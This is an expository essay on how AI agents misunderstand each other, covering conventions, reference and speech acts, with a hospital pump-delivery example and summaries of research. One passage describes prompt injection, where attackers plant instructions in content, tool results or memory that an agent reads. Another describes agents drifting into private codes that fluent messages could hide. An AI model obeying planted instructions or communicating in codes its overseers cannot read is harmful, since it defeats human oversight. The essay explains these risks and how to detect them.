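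A hospital's own records could mislead it in the same way. They might show that "ready" nearly always came before a successful collection, even though the hospital's agent was sending vans on a fixed timetable. To find out whether the agent uses the message, the hospital has to change only the message and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Why separately trained agents fail together

The agents in these experiments trained with the partner they would later work with. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied agents that meet for the first time and have no chance to adapt. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints from their partners.

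Agents trained by self-play, where a program practises with itself, averaged 23.97 points with their training partner. With partners trained separately by the same method, they averaged 2.52. One agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean "play the second card". As in the lamp game, the agents had learned different codes that each worked well with the original partner.

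The proposed remedy, other-play, relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it otherwise unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping all the red cards with all the blue ones changes nothing that matters. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose labels the program has shuffled at random. The agents look for the strategies that maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling. A code that depends on red meaning one thing and blue another will fail under most relabellings, so training discards it.

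Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they get a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, because a pair that trains together can get the full reward of 1. Strangers who pick among those nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out without having met.

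In Hanabi, other-play helped a great deal and cost almost nothing when agents played with their usual partner. The researchers combined it with an extra training task, designed for Hanabi, in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
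| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped more than other-play alone, probably because it led agents to act on facts about the cards. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with the best other-play agent, compared with 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that its designers have listed. The researchers listed colour swaps, but one agent still developed a private code in which a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card", because swapping colours doesn't affect a code that treats them all alike. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that two strategies can both be the best by other-play's standard and still fail when paired. They proved that a tie-breaking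 rule solves this problem as formally stated, but concluded that the formal statement must be missing something, since the aim was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Other-play also cannot create a convention when every code is arbitrary. If a program swaps the blue and yellow lamps at random, every lamp code scores ½ on average, so the agents need some other way to communicate. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) describes a card game of this kind. Alice sees whether a card is red or blue, and Bob has to guess. If he is right, each wins $5. Alice can send the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Partners with an agreed code should use the numbers. Strangers who use them win an average of $2.50 each, so Alice does better to show the card and keep $4. In Meta AI's method, called off-belief learning, Bob treats past messages as if a partner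 acting at random had sent them. He therefore learns nothing from the numbers, and Alice learns to show the card. In the hospital example, the equivalent might be to send a photograph of the certificate, which takes more data to send than the word "ready" but depends less on a code agreed in advance.

### Learning a stranger's language while acting

When two agents will meet repeatedly, the receiver can learn what its partner's signals mean. In *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* (Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein, 2006), each agent keeps a table of how likely each of its partner's words is to mean the same as each of its own. The agent acts on its best guess, then updates the table according to what happens.

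In one example, one agent calls the four squares of a grid 1, 2, 3 and 4, while its partner calls them A, B, C and D. The first agent already knows that A means 2. When it first hears "C", it gives squares 1, 3 and 4 a probability of ⅓ each and tries square 1. If that is right, C means 1, and B must mean 3 or 4. If it is wrong, C must mean 3 or 4, each with a probability of ½.

The researchers also tested the method on two agents that jointly ran a network of factory pumps, each with its own vocabulary of 100 items. The agents learned each other's language completely in about 12,000 steps. By step 2,900 they had learned a quarter of it but earned only about 6% of the total reward. They were earning reward at close to the maximum rate well before they had learned every word, because they rarely needed the remaining ones.

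The method has demanding conditions. The agents must share a goal, be able to describe everything relevant without penalty, and start with a limited set of plausible meanings. Whenever an agent favours a wrong translation, what it observes next must also make the right one more likely than the wrong one. Goldman and colleagues call such problems "suitable".

The pump message can fail this last condition. Suppose, as before, that the supplier announces every assembled pump as ready and that 60 of the 85 it announces are also certified. The hospital's agent starts out thinking that "ready" is equally likely to mean "assembled" or "certified". A single uncertified pump would show that it means "assembled". But a certified pump slightly favours the wrong reading, because every announced pump would be certified if "ready" meant "certified", compared with only 71% if it meant "assembled". After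 three certified pumps in a row, which happens about 35% of the time, the agent's probability for the correct reading has fallen from 50% to 26%. An uncertified pump will eventually arrive and expose the mistake, but the ward may need that pump the same day.

### What human language supplies

Developers train LLM agents on human text, so two models from different companies start out using words like "pump" and "ready" in much the same ways. Philosophers Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman hold that arbitrariness is a matter of degree and depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge. By that standard, English is hardly arbitrary for a model trained on English. Pretraining therefore supplies most of the convention that the Hanabi agents lacked.

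It supplies less where people themselves use a word in different ways. Suppose that a share p of speakers use "ready" for certified pumps and the rest use it for assembled ones, and that two agents each adopt a standard at random in those proportions. They will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 82% if p is 90%, but 50% if the two uses are equally common, the same as for two strangers in the lamp game. An LLM can know both uses and choose by context, so real agents should often do better, although "The pump for ward 3 is ready" gives them very little context.

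Joint training could also cause agents to lose the meanings they learned from human text, a process called language drift. The reward in a signalling game depends only on whether the receiver acts correctly. If a supplier and a hospital both came to use "delayed" for pumps that were ready, they would earn as much as before, so the reward does not keep them using words with their English meanings. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès note that their proofs hold for any starting weights above zero. In their model, a much larger starting weight for the English meaning makes other codes less likely but never rules them out. A related drift occurred during training in the picture game, where the sender's representations first moved closer to the input, then away from it as the agents learned to communicate.

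LLMs are far more complex than urns, and developers can limit their drift by continuing to train them on human text or by penalising departures from the original model's word probabilities. How far a pair drifts should depend on the strength of these measures and on how much the agents would gain from a private code. Drift would be hard to notice from the messages alone, because the sentences could remain fluent while their meanings changed. Developers could detect it with the test that exposed the Hanabi agents. If two agents succeed together but do much worse with partners from outside their training, they have probably developed a private code.

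### Exchanging vectors in place of words

Agents trained together often send each other internal vectors, which lack the shared conventions of human language. *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Justus, 2026) describes many systems whose messages are encoded observations or hidden states, and reports that learned communication has improved performance in tasks from small games to complex video games. Most of these systems don't represent whether the receiver has understood a message. They rely on joint training to get the sender and receiver to use messages in the same way. Justus proposes training a separate component to establish shared beliefs, but hasn't yet tested it.

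The difficulty for strangers is greater than in Lewis's game. Suppose a sender transmits a vector h and the receiver multiplies it by a matrix W. If the sender transforms its vectors by any invertible matrix R, and the receiver compensates, the result is the same:

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh.

There are infinitely many such codes, compared with n! in Lewis's game, and success at the task does not favor any of them. Two networks may represent the same things with the same pattern of similarities and still be unable to decode each other's vectors. The measure that Bouchacourt and Baroni used would not detect this, because rotating all of one agent's vectors leaves the similarities between them unchanged.

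Two copies of the same model avoid this problem because their vectors use the same coordinates. If a hospital and a supplier bought their agents from different companies, they would need a translator trained on both models, and their staff could no longer check a message by reading it.

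## Referential ambiguity: which thing is meant

Two agents that use every word the same way can still think of different things, because most phrases fit more than one thing. Referring to something means picking it out to say something about it. In "The pump for ward 3 is ready", "the pump for ward 3" is supposed to pick out one pump, and "is ready" makes a claim about it.

In the simplest failure, the phrase fits several things the receiver knows about. If the hospital has both an infusion pump and a feeding pump on order for ward 3, its agent can detect the ambiguity by checking its own order book.

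Checking the records doesn't help if the agents' records differ. Suppose a nurse ordered the infusion pump by telephone and nobody entered the order, while the feeding pump is coming from another company. The supplier's agent knows only about the infusion pump, and the hospital's agent knows only about the feeding pump. Each finds exactly one pump that fits the phrase, so neither has a reason to ask which one is meant.

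The agents may also differ on what counts as one item. The supplier sells pumps, stands and tubing separately, so by "the pump" its agent means the device alone. The hospital's register has a single entry for all three, because a nurse needs all three to treat a patient. Both agents have the same order in mind, but the hospital sends for a complete set and collects only the device, which it can't use without the stand and tubing.

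Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, write C(m, S) for the set of things that a mention m could plausibly refer to, given everything the agent can find in its environment S. The mention is ambiguous when

|C(m, S)| > 1.

(Other models of interpretation give each candidate a probability.) This definition covers the two pumps in the order book. It does not cover the telephone order if each agent applies it separately, because each agent's set contains only one pump, and it is a different pump for each agent. The definition also assumes that someone has already decided what counts as one thing.

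### Acting on the wrong record

Babu and Indukuri tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about "the launch" when several people or projects fit. Other tasks involved near-duplicate records, old and new versions of a document, or names that stood for different things in different systems. The agents always chose the right tool, but when they acted directly, they used it on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents that had to tie each mention to a specific record before acting made no such errors, but they completed fewer tasks because they did not act when the target was unclear. The tasks were designed to be confusing, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

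Whether an agent notices a second candidate depends heavily on what its search shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. They varied how many reservations matched and how much of this the search revealed, then measured how often the agents went ahead. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra):

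| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are far more careful, but only when something tells them that there may be another record. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better without such a sign. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one match or two, then

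P(acts before asking | one match) = P(acts before asking | two matches).

Suppose the hospital's search returns only the first match, 10% of messages about pumps fit two pumps, and the sender is equally likely to mean either. An agent that always acts will choose the wrong pump 5% of the time. It can avoid this only by asking every time, including the 90% of cases where only one pump fits. The hospital would do better to fix the search so that it returns every match.

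In tau-bench, a common test for customer service agents, one search tool returns the first customer who matches a name and postcode. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the tool returned the added customer, 13 agents, nearly all from the earlier group, changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

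### Quine's rabbit

The disagreement over whether "the pump" includes its stand is a mild form of a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl.

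But whenever a rabbit is present, so are the parts of the rabbit, and so is a brief stage in the rabbit's life. The speaker would agree on exactly the same occasions if "gavagai" referred to one of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replied that the words she translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. He thought behaviour was the only possible evidence, so he concluded that there is no fact about what the word refers to, not just that the linguist cannot discover it.

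One reply is that people share biases about what deserves a name. The linguist's guess rests on a maxim, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts and moves as a whole against its background. Quine accepted this maxim as a practical guide but denied that it gave the choice of referent an objective basis.

Another reply is that further conversation would expose a wrong translation. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed versions of the question about the ear and the foot. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that a translator can always save a strange reading by changing the translation of other words, however unnatural the result. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves every scientific theory open in this way, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that even all the physical facts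 together would not fix a translation. That establishes his conclusion only for someone who agrees that nothing else could fix it. John Searle and others think his conclusion leads to the absurd result that speakers don't know what they mean.

The hospital doesn't need to settle this debate. If two readings of "pump" match in every possible situation, they lead to the same actions, so by Abbaschian's test the difference is not a misunderstanding. A supplier that spoke only of undetached pump parts would still deliver a pump. The hospital should worry about readings that have matched so far but could differ in future. If the supplier has always packed tubing in the same box, the hospital can't tell from past deliveries whether "the pump" includes the tubing, but it could find out by asking.

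LLMs that learned from similar text also start with far more in common than Quine's linguist and speaker. They share the English words for "same" and "part of" and have picked up the human habit of naming whole objects, so little of the rabbit problem remains for them. They still face variation within English, where "the pump" can mean either the device or the complete set.

Shared habits can also hide an ambiguity. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) examined sentences in which "it" could refer to an engine and a boxcar together or to only one of them. Models tended to choose the same reading as people when the text mentioned the candidates directly, but they didn't notice the ambiguity unless told to look for it. Two agents with the same default reading will usually agree, but by luck. If one has been reading a price list and the other an equipment register, they may choose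 different readings without either noticing the ambiguity.

### How people settle on a name

Psychologists use reference games to study how people agree on a referent. In these games, one player has to get another to identify a target among several things. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used tangrams, figures made from seven simple shapes, which suit the purpose because they have no standard names. Eight pairs of students took part. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in a given order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

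Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight by the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of figures. One director began by saying that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", with two arms out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater".

Elimination explains only a small part of this. The last figure in a round needs almost no description because it is the only one left. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive figure. If they had relied only on elimination, the decline should have been as steep in the sixth round, but it was just 0.4 words per figure. By then the pairs had names for the figures that worked no matter which others were left.

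Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by treating reference as joint work. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more or suggests something else. Matchers asked for more on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The share of exchanges in which the director named a figure and the matcher simply accepted rose from 18% to 84%. An earlier experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. Psychologists call the resulting agreement between two partners a conceptual pact.

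### LLM agents in the same games

In Hernandez and Wilson's *PARLEY*, pairs of GPT-4o agents did worst on a version of the tangram game, solving 34% of the puzzles. One agent had to pick its partner's four figures from a set of eight, some of which looked very similar. People succeed 78% to 96% of the time in related experiments, though the formats differ. The GPT-4o pairs did better when one agent guided the other across a map (55%), when each could place only one of two symbols on a shared grid (73%), and when they looked for differences between two versions of a scene (80%).

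Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in all 400 conversations, including the successful ones, and then sorted the 1,621 errors into six groups. Poor establishment of shared reference, such as a vague mention of "some items near the towel", accounted for 17.4% of the errors. Errors of this type appeared in 63% of failed conversations but also in 42% of successful ones. Ignoring feedback was a much clearer sign of failure, appearing in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. In one tangram game, for example, an agent went back to a row that the program had already rejected. With better descriptions alone, the agents would therefore not have solved many more of these puzzles.

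*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra turns help agents establish which thing is meant, as talking back and forth can help people. Each agent had a budget of 128 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. When one agent had to identify the photograph or tangram that the other described, all five models did worse with more turns. The extra turns should not have hurt, because a pair can always split a two-turn conversation into 16 shorter turns. The models did worse mainly because they stopped too early. With 16 turns available for a photograph, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

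People in a related photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than the models, and used only about 60 tokens per picture between them. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose from more pictures than the models did.

In another of the games, which resembles the hospital's problem, each agent had a table of people, and the pair had to find the one person who appeared in both. Extra turns did help here, but mainly because the agents could make more guesses. With 16 turns, a program that proposed records at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on.

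More recent models can do well at tangrams. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares how 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and 42 pairs of people described 20 coloured pieces to each other. The agents identified the right piece in 95% of rounds and the people in 99.8%, but only the people developed short names. Near the end of a game, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. Where people ended up saying "the batman", an agent would describe a "lime-green three-pronged crown" and the shape it sat on.

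The agents used the same words as their partners, but this overlap came from long descriptions and a common vocabulary, and hardly at all from anything the partners had worked out together. Wang and colleagues tested this by matching messages about the same piece from agents in different games, at similar points in each game. Agents shared wording in 98% of turns whether or not they had played together. People shared wording with their real partners in about one turn in five, and hardly ever when matched with a stranger.

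This evidence is also about agents with similar training. Two GPT-5 agents that have never interacted describe a shape in much the same words, but agents from different developers may be less alike. The agents also had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions, because each piece came up 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 for people. However, people were already using shorter descriptions by the second mention, though neither group was asked to be brief.

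*TRACE* (2026) cites similar results from Imai and colleagues, in which leading models differed from human pairs on at least three of four measures of how partners establish common ground. But models can be trained to form short names for things. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained for both success and brevity. Over the course of games with human listeners, their messages about photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by 16%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Training for brevity alone produced short messages that worked less well. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models also got better at forming short names after training on ordinary human conversations, without practising the game.

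Agents without short names use more tokens, but this isn't a failure of reference. It may even be an advantage in a hospital, because a description that any stranger can follow still works when a different agent takes over the next day, whereas "the ice skater" means nothing to someone who missed the earlier rounds. However, even a long description can't distinguish two pumps of the same model in identical boxes.

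### What identifiers and ontologies settle

The obvious engineering solution is to give each thing its own identifier, so the supplier's agent could write that pump 20417 is ready. Agents can also share an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. It could state that a pump, a stand and a tubing set are separate items, and that an infusion kit contains all three.

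These tools resolve a lot of ambiguity. The hospital's agent can use the number to tell whether the message concerns the infusion pump or the feeding pump. If a nurse ordered the pump by telephone, the agent will search for 20417, find nothing and know that its records are incomplete. It can also tell from the ontology that the supplier is not promising a stand.

Zhao and colleagues found that a similar fix worked for the two customers with the same name. They changed the search so that it returned an account only after the customer gave a matching street address. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when there was no second customer (66.0%), and never changed the wrong account. The fix relies on customers knowing their address and giving it truthfully.

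Agents also have to use the identifiers they have. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), two agents in a simulated environment mostly referred to objects by the simulator's identifiers when their messages were limited, but by phrases such as "the lamp" when they could write freely.

An identifier settles which record two agents mean, but they may still take that record to stand for different things. Suppose a supplier's agent tells a hospital's agent that order line 88, a pump, is ready. The supplier found a fault in the original pump during a final test and replaced it with another of the same model. The supplier's agent uses "order line 88" to mean whichever pump will fill the order, while the hospital's agent takes it to mean the pump whose safety certificate the hospital filed last week. The hospital therefore puts an uncertified pump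 on the ward, even though both agents are looking at the right record.

A serial number would prevent this mistake, but not similar ones. If a technician replaces the motor and the circuit board, the manufacturer may say the pump is still 20417 because the number belongs to the casing, while the hospital's inspector may say the pump she tested no longer exists. An ontology can settle the question if whoever wrote it anticipated the case.

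If rebuilds are rare, this difference could stay hidden through many deliveries, like the two standards for "ready". But unlike Quine's linguist, the hospital can ask the supplier what it does with the number after a rebuild.

The agents may also disagree about when a record is out of date. Suppose the supplier's system marked pump 20417 as ready on Monday. The supplier's agent treats the entry as true until someone changes it, so it sends no further message. The hospital's agent treats any status more than a day old as unknown, so on Wednesday it cancels the van. A timestamp shows the entry's age, but not how long the other agent will rely on it.

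Before the agents start work, developers can look for such differences by giving both the same awkward cases, such as a swapped pump, a rebuilt pump and an old entry, and comparing what each would do.

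## Pragmatic ambiguity: what the speaker is doing with the words

Suppose the supplier and the hospital both take "the pump for ward 3" to mean pump 20417 and "ready" to mean certified. The hospital's agent can still misunderstand the message, because the supplier's agent might be reporting a fact, asking for a van or asking for payment. This is pragmatic ambiguity, in which the words are clear but what the sender means or wants by saying them is not.

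### Reports, requests and orders

The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "illocutionary force", or force for short, for what someone does by saying something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a listener understands every word of "You'll be more punctual in the future" but can't tell whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. The same content can also have different forces. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" all involve the proposition that the door is shut, but the speaker asks whether it is true in the first, orders someone to make it true in the second and asserts it in the third.

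Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, writes this as F(p), where p is the content and F the force. He lists twelve ways forces differ. One of the most important is direction of fit, which he explains with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the detective realises that the man took pork chops and not bacon, he can cross out "bacon" and write "pork chops". The shopper can't correct his own mistake by changing his list, because his job was to buy what was on it.

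A report is like the detective's list and a request is like the shopper's. If the pump message is a report and the pump isn't ready, the supplier has to correct the message. If it is a request to collect the pump and the pump is still in the warehouse on Friday, the hospital has to send a van. A hospital agent that mistakes the request for a report might check the supplier's stock system, find that the pump is ready and conclude that it doesn't need to do anything.

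The force of an utterance depends on more than its words. Someone who says "I promise to read that novel" while asleep has promised nothing, which counts against L. Jonathan Cohen's 1964 argument that force adds nothing to meaning because those words already make the sentence a promise. Force also depends on who is speaking. Searle points out that a general who asks a private to clean the room is probably giving an order, whereas the private can only suggest or request that the general do it. "Move the delivery to Tuesday" may likewise be an instruction if it comes from the hospital's manager and only a request if it comes from the supplier. Formal agent languages label each message with its type, but labeling a message as an order doesn't give the sender the authority to issue one.

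Austin called a speech act a misfire if it fails, as when someone without the authority tries to name a ship, and an abuse if it succeeds but is insincere. A supplier's agent that promises delivery on Monday without intending to deliver has still made a promise, and the hospital can hold the supplier to it.

Taking a report as an order is one of the more dangerous confusions. A stock agent might write "Ward 3 is down to two sets of tubing" for a weekly summary, and the purchasing agent might respond by buying 200 sets. LLM agents are exposed to this confusion because their instructions and the material they work on both reach the model as text. An attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction in something the agent only needs to read. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several benchmarks that test agents against instructions hidden in outside content, tool results or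 the agent's memory. Grammar is little help in recognizing these instructions, since a planted sentence can be an ordinary imperative. The agent has to consider where the text came from and whether its source has any authority over the agent.

### What a message suggests without stating it

A message can also convey more than it states. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines a driver beside a stationary car who says he is out of petrol. A passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." She hasn't said that the garage is open, but her reply would be irrelevant unless she thought it might be open. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

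He explained implicatures with a cooperative principle, which is roughly that people make the contribution that the purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. He grouped the more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
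- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Suppose that the hospital's agent asks whether the infusion pump and the feeding pump are ready, and the supplier's agent answers, "The infusion pump is ready." The hospital's agent could reason as follows:

1. The answer covers only one of the two pumps.
2. The supplier's agent wants to be helpful and knows the state of both.
3. If the feeding pump were ready too, it would have mentioned it.
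4. The feeding pump is therefore not ready, and the supplier's agent expects the hospital to work this out.

The second step may be wrong, because the supplier's agent may not know about the feeding pump. In a similar example from Grice, someone asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less specific than the question requires, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town. Grice accepted that an implicature can be indeterminate when several explanations would make sense of the same remark. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. If the supplier's agent had added "I'm still checking on the other one", the hospital would have had no reason to conclude that the feeding pump wasn't ready.

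### Implicature and cooperation

All of this reasoning depends on the speaker being cooperative. Grice says that to find an implicature, the listener has to assume the speaker is observing at least the cooperative principle, and that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. Suppose the hospital asks whether the pump is ready and the supplier's agent replies, "It passed its electrical test this morning." If the hospital assumes the agent is cooperative, it can conclude that the pump is ready. But a supplier that wanted to avoid a penalty might give the same reply when the pump still has no certificate, because the reply is true.

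*Strategic conversation*, by Asher and Lascarides, argues that models built on strong cooperation don't apply where speakers' motives conflict, as in cross-examination or political debate. Using game theory, they prove that cooperation in Grice's sense is equivalent to speakers' preferences being aligned. They call an implicature safe when listeners can reliably treat it as a matter of public record. The hospital's and supplier's motives are partly shared and partly conflicting, so the hospital's agent can rely more on the supplier's hints about which pump to collect than on its hints about when payment is due.

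Berstler (2024), in *The Grice Is Right*, thinks that Grice needed the weaker assumption that speakers aim to appear to be cooperating. I find nothing in the pump case that counts against this.

The weaker assumption explains how the hospital's agent can work out what "It passed its electrical test" is meant to convey, whether or not the supplier is being helpful, but it doesn't give the hospital any reason to believe that message.

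Even honest, cooperative agents can fail to follow the maxims. Monz's *Modeling Ambiguity in a Multi-Agent System* turns some of the maxims into conditions for sending an ambiguous sentence. The sender must know that at least one reading is true but not yet common knowledge, and that the truth or falsity of every other reading is already common knowledge. If every sender meets these conditions, no receiver is ever in doubt. But in Monz's example, the sender breaks the last condition without realising it. The receiver gives the sender "full credit" for following the maxims and is left with two possible readings.

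### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's account doesn't show how strong an inference should be. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model gives each interpretation a probability. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced its basic form. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) considers RSA a better fit for LLMs than Grice's theory, which relies on assumptions about human speakers.

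The model has three layers, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out in full. A literal listener, L₀, knows only what the words mean:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · T(u, s).

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is the utterance, and P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was before hearing u. T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener scales the results to add up to 1.

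A speaker, S₁, chooses words by considering what the literal listener would make of them:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)]).

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. The rationality parameter α measures how consistently the speaker picks the most useful utterance. When α is near zero, she chooses almost at random among the true utterances.

Finally, a pragmatic listener, L₁, considers which states would have led such a speaker to say what she said:

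L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s).

Take a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects are equally likely, words cost nothing and α is 1. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object 50%. A speaker who means the blue circle does better with "circle", which would lead the literal listener to the right object every time, so she is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". The same calculation for each object gives the speaker's probabilities:

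| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in that column. The square has a probability of ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓), or 60%, and the circle 40%. But if the listener had thought beforehand that the circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the square, "blue" would more probably mean the circle.

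Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to place bets. Bets by 206 people on which word a speaker would choose had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions. Another 263 people acted as listeners and bet on which object a speaker meant. To measure prior expectations, the researchers told a third group that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. This group's bets correlated only weakly with the listeners' bets (0.19), but when the researchers used them as P(s) in the model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the listeners' bets. That correlation fell to 0.87 when they excluded cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100.

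Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula combines versions of Quality, Quantity and Manner. Quality is the strictest because a false utterance has a usefulness of log 0, or minus infinity. The speaker therefore never says anything false if something true is available. A hospital that used this model to interpret its supplier's messages would be assuming from the start that the supplier doesn't lie.

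The basic model also deals only with content. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) extends it to speech acts by replacing T(u, s) in the speaker's formula with a term that is 1 if the norms of the act allow the speaker to say u in state s, and 0 otherwise. For a simple version using the pump, suppose the supplier's agent is equally likely to be only reporting or requesting a van. "The pump is ready" suits both purposes, while "Please collect the pump" suits only the second. With α = 1, an agent that is only reporting always uses the first sentence, and one that is requesting a van uses it a third of the time. If the hospital's agent receives "The pump is ready", it should therefore assign a probability of 75% to a report and 25% to a request.

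### Partners who expect different things

For other values of α, the probability that "blue" means the square is

(2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3).

This is 60% when α is 1, 82% when it is 3 and 99.8% when it is 10. As the speaker approaches perfect rationality, the pragmatic listener approaches certainty. A literal listener who hears "blue" from a perfectly rational speaker still picks the circle half the time, although the speaker always means the square. The speaker and the literal listener both know what "blue" means, but the listener makes errors because he is wrong about how the speaker chooses her words.

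The reverse can happen too, when a listener expects a perfectly rational speaker but the speaker picks any true word at random. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) models such differences in an image-based version of Lewis's signalling game. With the three coloured shapes, each equally likely to be the target, the success rates are:

| | Literal listener | Listener who expects a perfectly rational speaker |
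|---|---|---|
| Speaker who picks any true word | 67% | 67% |
| Perfectly rational speaker | 83% | 100% |

With the careless speaker, the two listeners do equally badly, but the literal listener is uncertain when it has to guess, while the other listener is certain that "blue" means the square and is wrong half the time it hears the word. The hospital's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it assumed that a supplier wanting a van would always say so, while the supplier's agent thought that "ready" made the request obvious.

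### When to ask

A listener in doubt can ask. Suppose that its best guess is right with probability p, that acting on a wrong guess costs L, and that asking costs c, including the delay. If it acts at once, it loses (1 − p)L on average. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, it loses only c. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

With the 60/40 split, a question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.4 of the loss from picking the wrong object, or $400 if that loss is $1,000. A listener who is wrongly certain sets 1 − p to zero and never asks, so the rule depends on how well the listener estimates its own uncertainty.

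The two mistakes may also have different costs. Suppose the hospital loses $900 if it ignores a request to collect the pump and $100 if it sends a van that nobody asked for. If there is a 25% chance that the message is a request, the average cost is $225 for doing nothing and $75 for sending the van. The agent should send the van even though the message is probably just a report, and it should ask first only if the question costs less than $75.

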